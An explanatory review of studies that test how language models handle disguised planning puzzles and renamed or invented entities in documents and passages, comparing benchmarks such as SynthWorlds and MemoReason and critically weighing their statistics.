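QwQ did so well with the random letters because it recognised the puzzle as Blocksworld and translated the strings back, probably because its training data contained a similar version. It needed about 2,000 tokens of reasoning, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for typical successful solutions under the other disguises. Kharlapenko and colleagues conclude that the model has more trouble ignoring the usual meanings of words that belong together, such as gardening terms. The cooking terms are an exception, since the model did about as well with them as with invented words.

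To follow a word's meaning, they recorded the list of numbers that represents it at a given layer of the network as the model reasoned. They averaged these lists over many mentions and subtracted the average for all four actions:

*v*(attack) = *h*(attack) − ¼[*h*(attack) + *h*(succumb) + *h*(overcome) + *h*(feast)].

The remaining list represents what distinguishes "attack" from the other three actions. The researchers then measured how similar it was to the corresponding list for "illuminate", which means "pick up" in another vocabulary.

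The similarity grew as the model reasoned and levelled off after about 7,000 tokens, around when the model typically stopped examining single actions and began combining them into plans. The lists for different actions became less similar to each other. The lists also came to resemble those for "pick up" and the other standard actions in ordinary Blocksworld. So the model seems to form a representation of each action's role that is partly independent of its name.

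That doesn't yet mean the model uses it. To find out, Kharlapenko and colleagues took representations from late in successful solutions and inserted them early in the reasoning on 100 other puzzles. At each mention of an action or relation between the 1,500th and 2,500th token, they replaced the model's own numbers *h* with a mixture,

*h*′ = ⅔*h* + ⅓*v*,

and rescaled the result to the original length. If the late representations contain what the model has learned about the puzzle, supplying them early should help.

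It helped a little, with the best average gains between 1.4 and 1.8 percentage points. Random numbers inserted at the same layer as the largest gains changed accuracy by −0.4 points. With the original disguise, the gain was as high as 11 points, but that figure takes the best of four layers. Representations averaged over all vocabularies worked at least as well as those from the same vocabulary, which fits the idea that the representations describe roles instead of words. The statistical evidence is weak, though. The *p*-values for the successful conditions are between 0.021 and 0.044, and none would remain significant after the Holm–Bonferroni correction that Długosz and colleagues applied to the arithmetic results.

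Two other interventions support the same conclusion. Subtracting the learned representations from their own actions lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting them from the wrong actions. Replacing the model's numbers entirely with the averaged ones worked better when each action received its own averages than when the averages were shuffled among actions. Yet the model kept reasonable accuracy even when all the actions received the same numbers, so it must also store much of the relevant information elsewhere, perhaps in its representation of the surrounding text.

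Even random numbers improved accuracy in the early layers, where a word's ordinary meaning is presumably strongest. This suggests that part of QwQ's difficulty came from the words' ordinary meanings.

When Kharlapenko and colleagues gave QwQ's reasoning to the base model it was built from, the base model's representations shifted in much the same way, so the mechanism alone doesn't explain why reasoning models do better than others. Their explanation is that both models can adapt to new meanings, but only the reasoning model writes enough text to do so.

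### Renaming a quarter of the words at a time

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) separated a problem's difficulty from the readability of its names. They defined structural difficulty as the length of the shortest plan. A decades-old estimate, calculated as if actions never made a fact false, ranked problems in nearly the same order as this length did (a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 is perfect). Since renaming doesn't change this length, they could hold structural difficulty fixed and vary only the names.

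Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, solved 67.5% of 40 Blocksworld problems when the actions and relations kept their original names. On the same problems, it solved 62.5% with a quarter of those names replaced by meaningless tokens, 47.5% with half replaced, 37.5% with three quarters replaced and 40.0% with all replaced.

The fall from 27 solved problems to 16 is probably real. Both versions use the same problems, so the paired test from the Linda study applies. Debnath and colleagues give only the totals, which place the test statistic between 11/√37 and 11/√11, or 1.8 and 3.3. The usual threshold for significance is about 2. Neighbouring levels differ by only one to six problems, too few to show whether the decline is gradual.

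They attribute the whole drop to the names being harder to interpret. The model never declined to answer, but it produced more malformed and impossible actions. However, a model that understood the rules can still produce a malformed action by making a copying mistake. The model also had at most 2,048 tokens for its reasoning and plan together. If unfamiliar names made it reason longer, as they did with Gemini 3.1 Pro, it may sometimes have run out of tokens.

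In a second comparison from the same study, the model's accuracy did not drop. On separately generated sets of 40 problems, it solved 30% in standard Blocksworld and 35% in a disguised version with labels such as "pred7" and "act3". This is weaker evidence than the paired test because the two sets contain different problems, but it's a reminder that results from 40 problems can vary a lot. Qwen 2.5-14B, a smaller model from the same family, solved 40% of the standard problems and none of the disguised ones.

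### Familiar words or unfamiliar symbols?

A model may do worse on a problem with renamed actions because it had been relying on familiar words. Or it may reason as before but make more mistakes, or reach its length limit, because the new names are awkward to work with. A lower score fits both explanations, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

A model's mistakes can show why it fails. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), a model fine-tuned on planning problems solved none of the disguised Blocksworld problems. It tended to write the original Blocksworld actions instead of the renamed ones. This is clear evidence that it relied on familiar words, because a model that was merely bad at copying strings would have garbled the new names.

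QwQ solved 65% of the puzzles when the names were random letters and 29% when they were invented words. Both kinds of name are meaningless and unfamiliar, which suggests that awkward symbols were not its main problem. The obvious difference is that QwQ recognised the letter version as Blocksworld and could translate the letters back into familiar terms, although the letters may also have led it to recall an example.

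Supplying the translation in the prompt is a more direct test. Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 a full glossary explaining, for example, that "province" means "clear", and suggested that it solve the puzzle in terms of blocks and translate the answer back. GPT-4 solved 10% of the renamed problems this way, compared with about 35% of the standard ones. Without the glossary, it had solved almost none when given no example and about 4% when given one. So besides lacking the link between the two vocabularies, GPT-4 had trouble translating and planning in one go. Apparently nobody has repeated this test with a recent reasoning model. If a glossary closed the gap between renamed and standard problems for such a model, the likely cause would be the missing connection to familiar words, while a remaining gap would suggest that the model has trouble handling the symbols.

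Reducing how often a model has to handle the symbols also helps. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked models to write a Python program for each domain, which a computer then ran to solve 90 problems. The model had to understand the rules but didn't have to copy names through hundreds of steps. The researchers replaced the names with short labels, so that "at dog kitchen" became "p2 o1 o3". With the labels, programs that estimated the distance to the goal did noticeably better in three of ten domains and worse in two. Programs that chose the next action did better in one and worse in two, including Blocksworld. Renaming no longer hurt consistently, as one would expect if much of the usual drop in performance came from handling symbols over long plans. But each result comes from one selected program per domain, and short labels are easier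 to handle than random strings.

A change of setting can affect a model's performance even when the new words are readable. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, turned Blocksworld into a puzzle about networks, in which the table became a "root" and clear blocks became "leaves". As they increased the number of blocks to be stacked, Gemini 3 Pro began to fail at around 90 blocks in the network version, earlier than in Blocksworld. They suggest that the model had seen few problems of this kind in training. When they increased the height and number of towers as well, the model again made errors earlier in the network version, but solved some larger problems there than it did in Blocksworld.

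For the newest model in Corrêa and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the evidence leans towards awkward symbols, rather than lost meaning, as the cause of the drop. The model lost seven tasks in the domains it recognised and seven in those it did not. If it depended on familiar words, it should have lost many more in the unrecognised domains, where it had no known puzzle to translate back to. These numbers are small, though, and none of the seven domains with a loss lost more than seven tasks. A stronger test would use newly invented puzzles, which no model could recognise, and write each one in sensible words, short labels and long random strings. Comparing the labels with the strings would measure how much awkward symbols hurt performance, as it did with Malek and colleagues' logic formulas, and comparing the words with the labels would measure how much the model gains from meaning.

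## Parallel collections of documents about real and invented worlds

A planning puzzle includes all its rules, so a model can solve it without looking anything up. But to answer many practical questions, a model must first find the right documents, and familiar names may help it with both steps. To measure that help, researchers need a collection of linked documents in two versions, one with real names and one with invented names.

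*SynthWorlds* (Gu et al., 2025) pairs a collection of documents that uses real names with a parallel one that uses invented names, and gives models two tasks in each. Models did better with real names on both tasks, but on the question-answering task this advantage disappeared when they were given the documents that contained the answer.

### From facts to two sets of articles

Most of the experiments described so far replace the names in an existing text. Gu and colleagues instead start with facts from Wikidata, which stores them as links such as "Robert Silverberg, place of birth, Brooklyn", and write the invented version first.

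1. Sample the facts. Starting from the subjects of popular Wikipedia pages, a program follows links outwards for 11 rounds. It then keeps only a dense part of the network, where every entity has at least 19 links to others.
2. Rename the entities. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, proposes a name from a description of the entity's type, so a city gets a name that suits a city. If one name contains another and Wikidata links the two, they change together. Vancouver becomes Metronis, and George Vancouver, who gave the city its name, becomes Altheon Metronis. All dates move forward by 39 years, which keeps their order and the time between them.
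3. Write the invented articles. GPT-5-mini turns the facts about one entity into a short encyclopedia article.
4. Tag the names. The model marks names with their Wikidata numbers, which also serve as links between articles.
5. Restore the real names. The model swaps the invented names and dates for the originals and leaves the rest of the text alone.
6. Compare the versions. A program discards an article if its two versions link to different entities or if their wording differs too much.

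Writing the invented version first keeps the model from adding facts that aren't in the prompt. In an article about Austria, it might mention Vienna because of its training data, but that data contains nothing about an invented country, so the model has to keep to the facts in the prompt.

| Real world | Invented world |
| --- | --- |
| Robert Silverberg, born in Brooklyn on 15 January 1935 | Yardley Raleth Quor, born in Myrthwood on 15 January 1974 |
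| Nominated for the Hugo Award for Best Short Story in 1970 | Nominated for The Wordsmith's Triumph in 2009 |
| Mumbai, twinned with London and Yokohama | Crescendo, twinned with Calidore and Celestport |

A few kinds of fact, such as where something is located, make up much of Wikidata, so a plain random sample would consist mostly of those. Gu and colleagues therefore made the chance of following each kind of link proportional to the number of such links raised to the power 0.4. If an entity has 100 links of one kind and one of another, the program is about 6 times as likely to follow the common kind as the rare one, instead of 100 times.

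Renaming alone can leave a subject recognizable. A mountain 8,848 metres tall is identifiable as Everest under any name, so the researchers left out physical measurements and population figures. They also removed articles with common nouns that revealed the subject, such as "einsteinium" next to Einstein's new name. Finally, they told GPT-5-mini that each invented article described something real under changed names, asked it to identify the subject, and deleted every article it got right. This check is strict because a model taking the test gets no such hint. The check accounted for just over half of the total construction cost of $372.

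The articles seem accurate. Two researchers compared 28 articles with the 798 facts behind them and found no contradictions and only about 1% of the facts missing. The names are less reliable. One encyclopedia was renamed "The Midnight Library", the title of a 2020 novel. One of the six example questions printed for the real world is about when someone moved to "Arathon", an invented name that the conversion failed to replace. Leftover invented names make the real version harder and would shrink the measured advantage of real names.

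### Two tasks and one measure

The first task has 1,200 questions, each combining two to four facts from different articles. One asks what year the screenwriter of *The City on the Edge of Forever*, a Star Trek episode, was nominated for the Hugo Award for Best Short Story. One article names the screenwriter, Harlan Ellison, and another gives the year, 1971. In the invented world, the award is The Wordsmith's Triumph and the year is 2010. If the episode's new title were *The Glass Meridian*, the question would ask what year the screenwriter of *The Glass Meridian* was nominated for The Wordsmith's Triumph. Both versions require identifying the screenwriter and then finding the year of the nomination.

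In the other task, navigation, a model has to get from one page, such as Geoffrey Hinton's, to another, such as the actor Ryan Reynolds's, by clicking links. It can go back to earlier pages and has at most 30 steps. The shortest route is typically 5 clicks and never more than 11. The 1,000 pairs of pages are sorted by how many clicks someone choosing links at random would need on average, which ranges from 50 to 10 million.

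For both tasks, Gu and colleagues report the knowledge advantage,

KA = score in the real world − score in the invented world.

This is a familiarity gap, calculated from F1 on the questions and from the success rate in navigation. F1 here measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

### Questions with and without the documents

The researchers tested each model in four conditions: answering from memory, answering after a single search, alternating between reasoning and searching, and answering after receiving ten documents that included all the necessary ones. Each cell in the table gives F1 with real names, then with invented names.

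| Model | From memory | Single search | Alternating | Documents supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 21.6 / 0.2 | 49.8 / 24.4 | 54.3 / 38.1 | 88.1 / 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19.4 / 0.6 | 37.3 / 17.2 | 46.8 / 38.3 | 75.4 / 80.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17.1 / 1.6 | 41.0 / 20.2 | 30.7 / 18.4 | 66.4 / 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 21.6 / 1.8 | 43.5 / 22.1 | 38.3 / 23.6 | 73.6 / 82.8 |

From memory, models scored about 20 with real names and almost nothing with invented ones, so the renaming did keep them from using facts they had stored. A single search improved both scores but widened the gap between them by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 points for Gemini. Alternating between reasoning and searching made the gap 5.2 and 10.3 points smaller, respectively, than from memory. OpenAI's two openly released gpt-oss models also had a smaller gap in this condition, but mainly because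 their scores with real names fell compared with a single search. Gu and colleagues say these models struggled with the prompt format.

Every model did at least as well with invented names as with real ones when given the necessary documents. GPT-5-mini's 2.0-point gain may be due to chance, but the other three models gained 4.9 to 10.3 points. Unfamiliar names evidently didn't stop the models from combining facts across documents, although Tighidet and colleagues found the opposite when they supplied encyclopedia passages.

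The researchers' explanation is that memorised facts about real entities distract a model from the documents. Ambiguous questions may also contribute. The question about Arathon also refers to "the head of state of Kingdom of Bulgaria" and means Ferdinand I, but Bulgaria had three kings between 1908 and 1946. The reference is ambiguous for a model that has memorised this history, whereas a model's only information about the invented world's rulers comes from the documents. The scoring may contribute too. The correct answer to another question is "Henry Enfield Roscoe", and a model that answered "Sir Henry Roscoe" would lose points. A model can't have memorised another name for an invented person.

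### What renaming does to search

If models answer equally well when given the necessary documents, the gap in the search conditions must come mostly from searches that miss some of them. With real names, the first five results of a single search included about 56% of the necessary documents, compared with only 45% with invented names.

The search program, HippoRAG 2, uses a language model to extract names and facts from the documents. It also uses embeddings, here of whole texts, to find passages that resemble the question. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) describes a known weakness of this kind of search, which works well for famous entities but quickly loses accuracy for rare ones. The embedding often captures what kind of thing the question is about, such as a place, without distinguishing one place from another. Invented names are as rare as any real name, so this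 weakness could affect them too.

The questions make this worse because they leave out the intermediate names. An embedding model trained on texts about Star Trek may place the question about the screenwriter close to Harlan Ellison's article, even though the question never mentions him. With invented names, nothing connects the question to the screenwriter's article until the model has read the article about the episode.

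This would explain why alternating between reasoning and searching helped more in the invented world. Once a model has found the screenwriter's name, it can search for that name. For Gemini, the share of necessary documents found rose from 45.1% to 57.5% with invented names, but only from 56.1% to 60.6% with real ones. GPT-5-mini showed the same pattern, with a smaller improvement.

Poorer search can't be the whole explanation. When Gemini alternated between reasoning and searching, it found almost the same share of documents in both worlds (60.6% and 57.5%), yet its answers still scored 8.5 points higher with real names. The likely reason is that Gemini missed about 40% of the documents in each world and could fill in some of the missing facts from memory only in the real one.

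Because the articles are parallel, researchers could easily separate the two effects by giving a model matching sets of documents from both worlds, with the same ones missing from each. Any remaining advantage for real names would come from memory, and the rest of the original gap would come from worse search results.

### Navigating by names

Models navigated much better with real names than with invented ones, even when they could read the pages. In one condition they saw only the links on each page, and in the other they also saw its text. The table gives the percentage of target pages they reached with real names, then with invented names.

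| Model | Links only | Links and text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 50.8 / 19.8 | 52.3 / 30.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.1 / 15.6 | 41.5 / 28.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.6 / 13.2 | 31.5 / 22.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9 / 16.2 | 45.6 / 30.3 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 45.3 / 17.4 | 49.4 / 31.6 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 43.6 / 16.2 | 45.4 / 28.5 |

With links only, the gap was 31.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 20.5 for Gemini. Adding the text reduced it to 21.7 and 13.5. The text helped all six models more in the invented world, where it provided information that the names could not. Kimi-K2-Thinking, which reasons at length before acting, did no better than the ordinary version of the model and had nearly the same gap.

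To see whether models were using stored facts, Gu and colleagues looked for entities in the models' written reasoning that had not appeared on any page they had visited. For example, one model navigating to the Brussels metropolitan area reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium before it had seen the word "Belgium". When the models saw only links, GPT-5-mini mentioned such an entity in 48% of its steps and Gemini in 60%. When they also saw the text, the rates were 35% and 15%. In the invented world, both models' rates were zero.

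These rates confirm that the models drew on memory, but they don't explain the size of the gap very well. Gemini's rate fell by three quarters when it could read the text, while its gap fell by only a third. A model may also choose a link because of something it remembers without saying so.

Unlike a model answering a question with all the documents supplied, a model choosing a link can't yet read the page behind it and has to guess where the page leads. A model that has heard of Toronto can guess that "University of Toronto" leads towards Canada, but an invented university's name gives no such clue. Even a perfect reasoner would therefore need more clicks in the invented world, although the researchers describe the two versions as equally difficult because the network of links is identical.

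A lower score with invented names therefore doesn't show that a model reasons badly, since using what it knows about Toronto is a sensible way to navigate. A fairer comparison would add a short description of the page behind each link, written from the same facts in both worlds. If the gap then closed, as it did for the questions, missing information would be the cause.

### Training in a different invented world

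If incomplete search causes much of the gap in question answering, training a model to search better should narrow it. In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to answer questions about a fictional population whose members have relatives, friends, jobs and hobbies. A program used templates to write articles about these people and generated about 55,000 questions, such as "Who is the sister of the friend of Alice's parent?" The models could search the articles repeatedly, and the training rewarded them only for correct final answers. The researchers then tested the models on 500 questions from *SynthWorlds*, in both the real and invented versions.

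| Model | F1 before training (real / invented) | F1 after training (real / invented) | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.7 / 9.9 | 34.6 / 34.2 | 7.8 → 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.6 / 15.6 | 39.1 / 40.6 | 8.0 → −1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.6 / 3.8 | 30.8 / 27.0 | 4.8 → 3.8 |
| Phi-4-mini | 17.3 / 10.3 | 26.7 / 18.3 | 7.0 → 8.4 |

Training in fictional worlds closed the gap only for the two Qwen models, although Kabra and colleagues write that it closes the gap. The changes for Llama and Phi are small enough to be due to chance. All four models became much better with both kinds of name, so the Qwen models didn't close the gap by getting worse at questions with real names.

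The models' search behaviour fits this pattern. After training, the Qwen models searched more often when a question involved more steps. Llama did too, up to a point, but then levelled off, while Phi didn't adjust its searching at all. With only four models, the match could be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if the gap came from stopping the search too early.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on an equal number of real questions, which people had written about Wikipedia. Qwen2.5-3B's gap then grew from about 8 points to 11. The researchers think this happened because real questions let a model take shortcuts through memorised facts. But the fictional questions also involve up to seven steps, while most of the real ones need only one or two and so give a model less practice at repeated searching. Training on long chains of real facts would show whether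 the invented names matter.

### Using invented names to detect guesses

A model that fills in missing facts from memory may give an answer that its documents don't support. *Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses invented names to detect such answers. Suppose someone asks who runs P&G and supplies passages that discuss its products but never name its chief executive. A model may still give a name it remembers, which it can't do if the company's name is invented.

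The method works as follows:

1. Get the model's answer to the original question and passages.
2. Replace all the names in both with invented ones of the same type, in three different ways, and ask again each time.
3. Translate each new answer back into the original names.
4. Keep the original answer if at least 60% of the translated answers match it, which with three versions means two. Otherwise, decline to answer.

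If π is a renaming and *y*(π) is the answer to the renamed question, that answer passes when π⁻¹(*y*(π)) equals the original answer *y*. The answer should change along with the names, as a plan does when its actions get new names.

Nguyen and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on questions whose passages didn't justify any answer. The model declined to answer 5.1% of them when asked directly and 70.1% with the renaming check. On HotpotQA, a set of answerable questions that require several passages, it declined only 0.3% with the check, and its accuracy rose from 93.2% to 93.9%. An alternative method, which tests whether the passages are sufficient, led the model to decline about as many of the unanswerable questions (70.7%) but also 14.3% of the answerable ones.

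The check requires four answers instead of one, and it can't catch every unsupported answer. If the passages about P&G mention its head of marketing, a model might mistake that person for the chief executive in every version. The answers would then match, and the check would miss the error.

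## Encyclopedia passages with every name and number invented

*SynthWorlds* leaves out most numbers other than dates. MemoReason, a benchmark by Tighidet and colleagues (September 2026), includes such numbers and replaces them along with the names. It uses the opening sections of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as Toyota and the Apollo programme. Each passage has 12 questions and ten rewritten versions with new names, dates and numbers, so models answer 1,200 questions about the real passages and 12,000 about the rewritten ones.

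### A passage and its rules

The researchers turned each passage into a template, much as GSM-Symbolic does with arithmetic problems, and added rules to keep the new version coherent. This short passage is adapted from an example in their instructions for drafting the rules:

> Nora joined the Oak Street science club in 2022. Her brother Sam, an 8-year-old, joined in 2023, a year later. The club won 3 robotics rounds and 2 quiz rounds that spring, 5 in all. It adopted its charter, a 19th-century document, in 1875.

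| Rule | Original | Invented version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The second year is one more than the first | 2022, 2023 | 2016, 2017 |
| Sam is a child, older than 4 and younger than 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Robotics wins plus quiz wins equal the total | 3 + 2 = 5 | 4 + 6 = 10 |
| The charter's year falls in the stated century | 1875, 19th | 1762, 18th |

With invented names, the result might be:

> Quenra joined the Ostrane Lane science club in 2016. Her 10-year-old brother Dovrik joined a year later, in 2017. The club won 4 robotics rounds and 6 quiz rounds that spring, 10 in all. It adopted its charter, an 18th-century document, in 1762.

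The researchers instructed a language model to propose names that fit the text, so that a left-wing party, for example, wouldn't get a monarchist name. A solver then chose numbers that satisfied all the rules. When a description such as "the greatest sprinter" would still have identified someone, the researchers made it vaguer.

The questions are of three kinds, depending on how rewriting the passage affects the correct answer. The answer to "In what year did Sam join?" changes with each version. The answer to "How many years after his sister did Sam join?" is always one, because a rule fixes the interval. The passage doesn't answer "Who founded the club?", so the model should say that it can't tell. Every passage has four questions of each kind: one that only requires finding a fact, and one each that requires arithmetic, reasoning about dates, and some other inference.

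Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the templates, rules and questions, and 15 people checked them, correcting almost half of the questions and answers. The whole process took about 200 hours, or two hours per passage. A later audit found another 15 faulty questions, about 1.4% of the set at the time, and the researchers fixed them.

Rules are easy to get wrong, as an example in the drafting instructions shows. In the full version, Sam arrives at a fair with 4 friends and meets 3 other children. The passage gives the group size as 7, but it should be 8 counting Sam. The sample rule adds two to the number of friends, which gives 6.

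### Results for nine models

Tighidet and colleagues told the models to use only the passage and to reply with just the answer. If a reply didn't match the answer key exactly, another language model judged whether it meant the same thing. In a trial of 200 replies, all of its verdicts matched a person's.

The last column of the table covers only the reasoning questions whose answers change, which make up a quarter of the total.

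| Model | Real passages | Invented passages | Overall gap (points) | Drop on reasoning questions with new answers (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67% | 92.30% | 3.37 | 7.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.67% | 90.28% | 3.38 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.75% | 88.80% | 2.95 | 6.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.75% | 87.65% | 3.10 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 89.08% | 86.34% | 2.74 | 6.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 87.25% | 85.91% | 1.34 | 6.5 |
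| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.25% | 76.88% | 1.37 | 6.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.92% | 75.61% | 5.31 | 8.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 69.25% | 66.42% | 2.83 | 7.8 |

Every model did worse on the invented passages, by 1.3 to 5.3 points overall. On the reasoning questions with new answers, the drop was 6.5 to 8.1 points and statistically significant for all nine models. These questions make up a quarter of the total and account for more than half of Claude's overall drop.

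The paper's abstract reports a much larger drop, up to 15.7%. That figure is for one model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, on one type of question, inference with a new answer. It is based on 100 questions, and its 95% interval runs from 6.5 to 24.8 points. Because it is the largest of 108 imprecise estimates, one for each combination of model and question type, it probably overstates the real effect. The other models lost 7.4 to 12.6 points on the same questions. Accuracy may fall most on inference questions because they vary more than arithmetic questions, which are common in training data.

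Scores dropped much less when the correct answer stayed the same. Changes on these reasoning questions ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5, and only three of the nine models did significantly worse. If unfamiliar names made reasoning harder in general, scores on these questions should have dropped too, since they use the same invented passages. The questions were hard enough to show an effect, as OLMo-3-7B-Instruct answered 58% of them correctly on the real passages, compared with 69% of all questions.

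Scores may drop on invented passages because the new answers are harder to produce, for example because they are unfamiliar names or come from harder sums. Errors in the answer key could also lower scores. A program calculates the correct answer for an invented passage from a formula, and a mistake in the formula would count correct replies as wrong for every model. This would fit the fact that the drops are very similar for models of very different ability. But people checked the formulas, so such mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole drop.

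### Names or numbers

The rewriting changes names and numbers together, so the overall gap doesn't separate their effects. In an appendix, Tighidet and colleagues changed them separately for three models, using the questions whose answers stay the same. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct lost 3.8 points with new names and 0.6 with new numbers and dates. Qwen3.5-35B lost 1.7 points with new names and 4.5 with new numbers and dates. OLMo-3-7B-Think had no significant loss from either change.

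The appendix reports the number of wrong replies to reasoning questions with new answers when the real names stay and only the numbers and dates change. Combining those counts with the main results gives the following error rates.

| Model | Original passage | New numbers and dates only | Everything new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.0% | 10.2% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 18.3% | 27.5% | 24.8% |
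| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 25.0% | 28.5% | 33.1% |

Claude made almost as many errors with the real names as with the invented ones, and Qwen made more with the real names. So at least for these two models, the drop can occur without unfamiliar names, which makes it hard to accept the paper's description of the gap as an effect of familiarity alone.

The comparison is confounded, though, because a real name with a false date conflicts with what the model has learned, which could cause errors that invented names avoid. The two kinds of rewriting might then produce similar error totals for different reasons. With the real names, Claude got more arithmetic questions wrong (139 against 102) but fewer inference questions (98 against 136). Some inference questions probably have names as answers, and those answers don't change when only the numbers do. Testing new names alone on these questions would help,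 and the researchers have released the passages needed for it.

The training data for OLMo-3-7B-Think is public, so the researchers could check whether passages whose names appear in it more often showed a larger drop. They found no sign of this (the correlation was −0.10, with an interval from −0.25 to 0.03). Frequency is only a rough measure of what a model has learned, but a simple memory effect should have made the correlation positive.

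### Partly invented passages

If a passage mixes real and invented details, it may contradict what a model knows about the names that remain. To see whether this makes questions harder, Tighidet and colleagues replaced between 10% and 90% of the names and numbers, chosen at random, and tested seven models. Accuracy was lowest when they replaced 50% to 80%. Claude's accuracy, for example, fell from 95.67% to 91.88% when they replaced 80% of the names and numbers, then rose to 92.30% when they replaced all of them.

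The recovery was between 0.4 and 0.9 points for six models and almost zero for the seventh. These recoveries are small enough to be due to chance, so a partly invented passage is at most slightly harder than a fully invented one. The rules in these passages still hold after each partial replacement, which may avoid the worst contradictions caused by swapping only the answer.

### More reasoning

Models that reason at greater length answered more questions correctly, but they didn't close the gap. OLMo-3-7B comes in a version that writes out its reasoning (Think) and one that doesn't (Instruct). In one invented passage, a country was liberated in 1938 and a council formed in 1949. Asked how many years separated the two events, Instruct answered 9, while Think worked through the subtraction and got 11.

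Across all the reasoning questions, Think scored 15.0 points higher than Instruct on the real passages and 12.6 points higher on the invented ones, so its gap between real and invented passages was 2.4 points wider than Instruct's. The researchers conclude that chain of thought improves accuracy but not robustness.

The wider gap came entirely from questions that the passage doesn't answer. On those, Instruct scored 4.2 points higher with the invented passages, while Think scored 5.5 points lower. When the passage did contain an answer, Think was no more sensitive to the rewriting than Instruct. The two versions dropped by nearly the same amount when the answer changed (8.1 and 7.8 points), and Think dropped less when the answer stayed the same (3.2 points against 6.0). The versions also differ in their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of chain of thought.

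Users can choose how much effort the GPT-OSS models spend on reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B had a gap of 3.10 points at low effort, 4.35 at medium and 4.36 at high, and the differences between these gaps could be due to chance. Medium effort gave the highest accuracy on both kinds of passage.

### Do models repeat the original answer?

A model could do well on the real passages by recalling memorised answers instead of reasoning. Tighidet and colleagues tested for this by checking how often a wrong answer about an invented passage was the correct answer for the real one. The rate for reasoning questions ranged from 1.0% for OLMo-3-7B-Think to 3.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. They conclude that models seldom fail by recalling the original fact.

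Their averaging method can make these rates look too low. For each question, they take the share of wrong answers that repeat the original, counting it as zero if there are no wrong answers, then average over all the questions. A model that is usually right will therefore have a low rate even if all its wrong answers repeat the original.

The appendix describes this method for a follow-up test, but the main results seem to use it too. Claude gave 41 wrong answers to the questions that only require finding a fact, so a single repeated answer would be 2.4% of them, but the table lists 1.0%. On the reasoning questions, Claude's published rate of 2.0% could mean anywhere from about 6 to 60 repeats among its 325 wrong answers, or 2% to 19%.

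A bigger problem is that the invented names give a model nothing to recall. A model that had memorised every answer about the real passages but couldn't read at all would score 100% on those passages and fail on the invented ones. Its rate of original answers on the invented passages would still be close to zero, because a question about Quenra wouldn't prompt it to recall Nora. A low rate therefore shows that models rarely recognise the original passage and answer from memory, but it doesn't show how they got the real passages right.

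The version with real names and new numbers is a better test, because the names can still prompt a memorised answer. The four models' rates, calculated in the same way, were 1.95% to 3.22%. This is more convincing evidence that models don't usually replace the number in the text with a memorised one, although the averaging means the true figure could be higher. For Claude, up to about 28% of the wrong answers could be repeats.

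Even so, memory may have helped with the original passages, where it agrees with the text. A model could use recalled facts to confirm an answer or fill in a step it missed. Researchers could test this by asking the questions about the original passages without showing the model the passages. If the gap were much larger on questions that a model could answer without the text, recall would be a likely cause.

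### Why SynthWorlds found the opposite

When *SynthWorlds* gave models all the necessary documents, they did better with invented names. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, the two models tested in both studies, scored 10.3 and 9.2 points higher with invented names in *SynthWorlds*, but 3.1 and 3.4 points lower in *MemoReason*.

The treatment of numbers is probably an important difference. SynthWorlds shifts all dates by the same amount, while MemoReason draws new values, which can make the arithmetic harder. Much of the performance drop in MemoReason appears even when the names are real. When only the names were changed, just one of the three models tested did significantly worse on the questions whose answers stayed the same.

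The order in which the researchers wrote the two versions may also matter. SynthWorlds starts with invented names and then inserts the real ones, while MemoReason starts with real articles. In both studies, models did worse on the version written second, as they would if the conversion introduced mistakes. The real version of SynthWorlds, for example, still contains some invented names.

MemoReason also accepts any answer with the right meaning, whereas a model can lose points in SynthWorlds for using another name for a real person.

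The tasks differ too. In SynthWorlds, the model receives ten documents, some of them irrelevant, and must write out its reasoning. Facts it remembers about real people may distract it more across ten documents than in a single short passage. In MemoReason, the model gives only the answer, although the results for GPT-OSS-20B suggest that more reasoning wouldn't reverse the gap. Testing the same models on SynthWorlds documents with new numbers, or on MemoReason passages with only the names changed, would show which of these differences matters most.

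### Renaming the characters in a story

Stories make it easier to change names without changing any numbers or answers. In *Beyond Math*, Jiang and Ferraro (2024) tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 on six tasks about television series, films and novels, such as working out who is speaking or describing a character's personality. Replacing the characters' names with names from another culture lowered the models' accuracy by up to 45%. People's accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points, and they judged none of the renamed questions unsolvable, so the rewriting had done little damage to the questions.

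Only part of the models' drop in performance is a failure of reasoning. Someone who knows *The Big Bang Theory* can recognise Sheldon's way of speaking, and it is reasonable to identify him that way. Jiang and Ferraro argue that models should use such background knowledge selectively rather than avoid it altogether.

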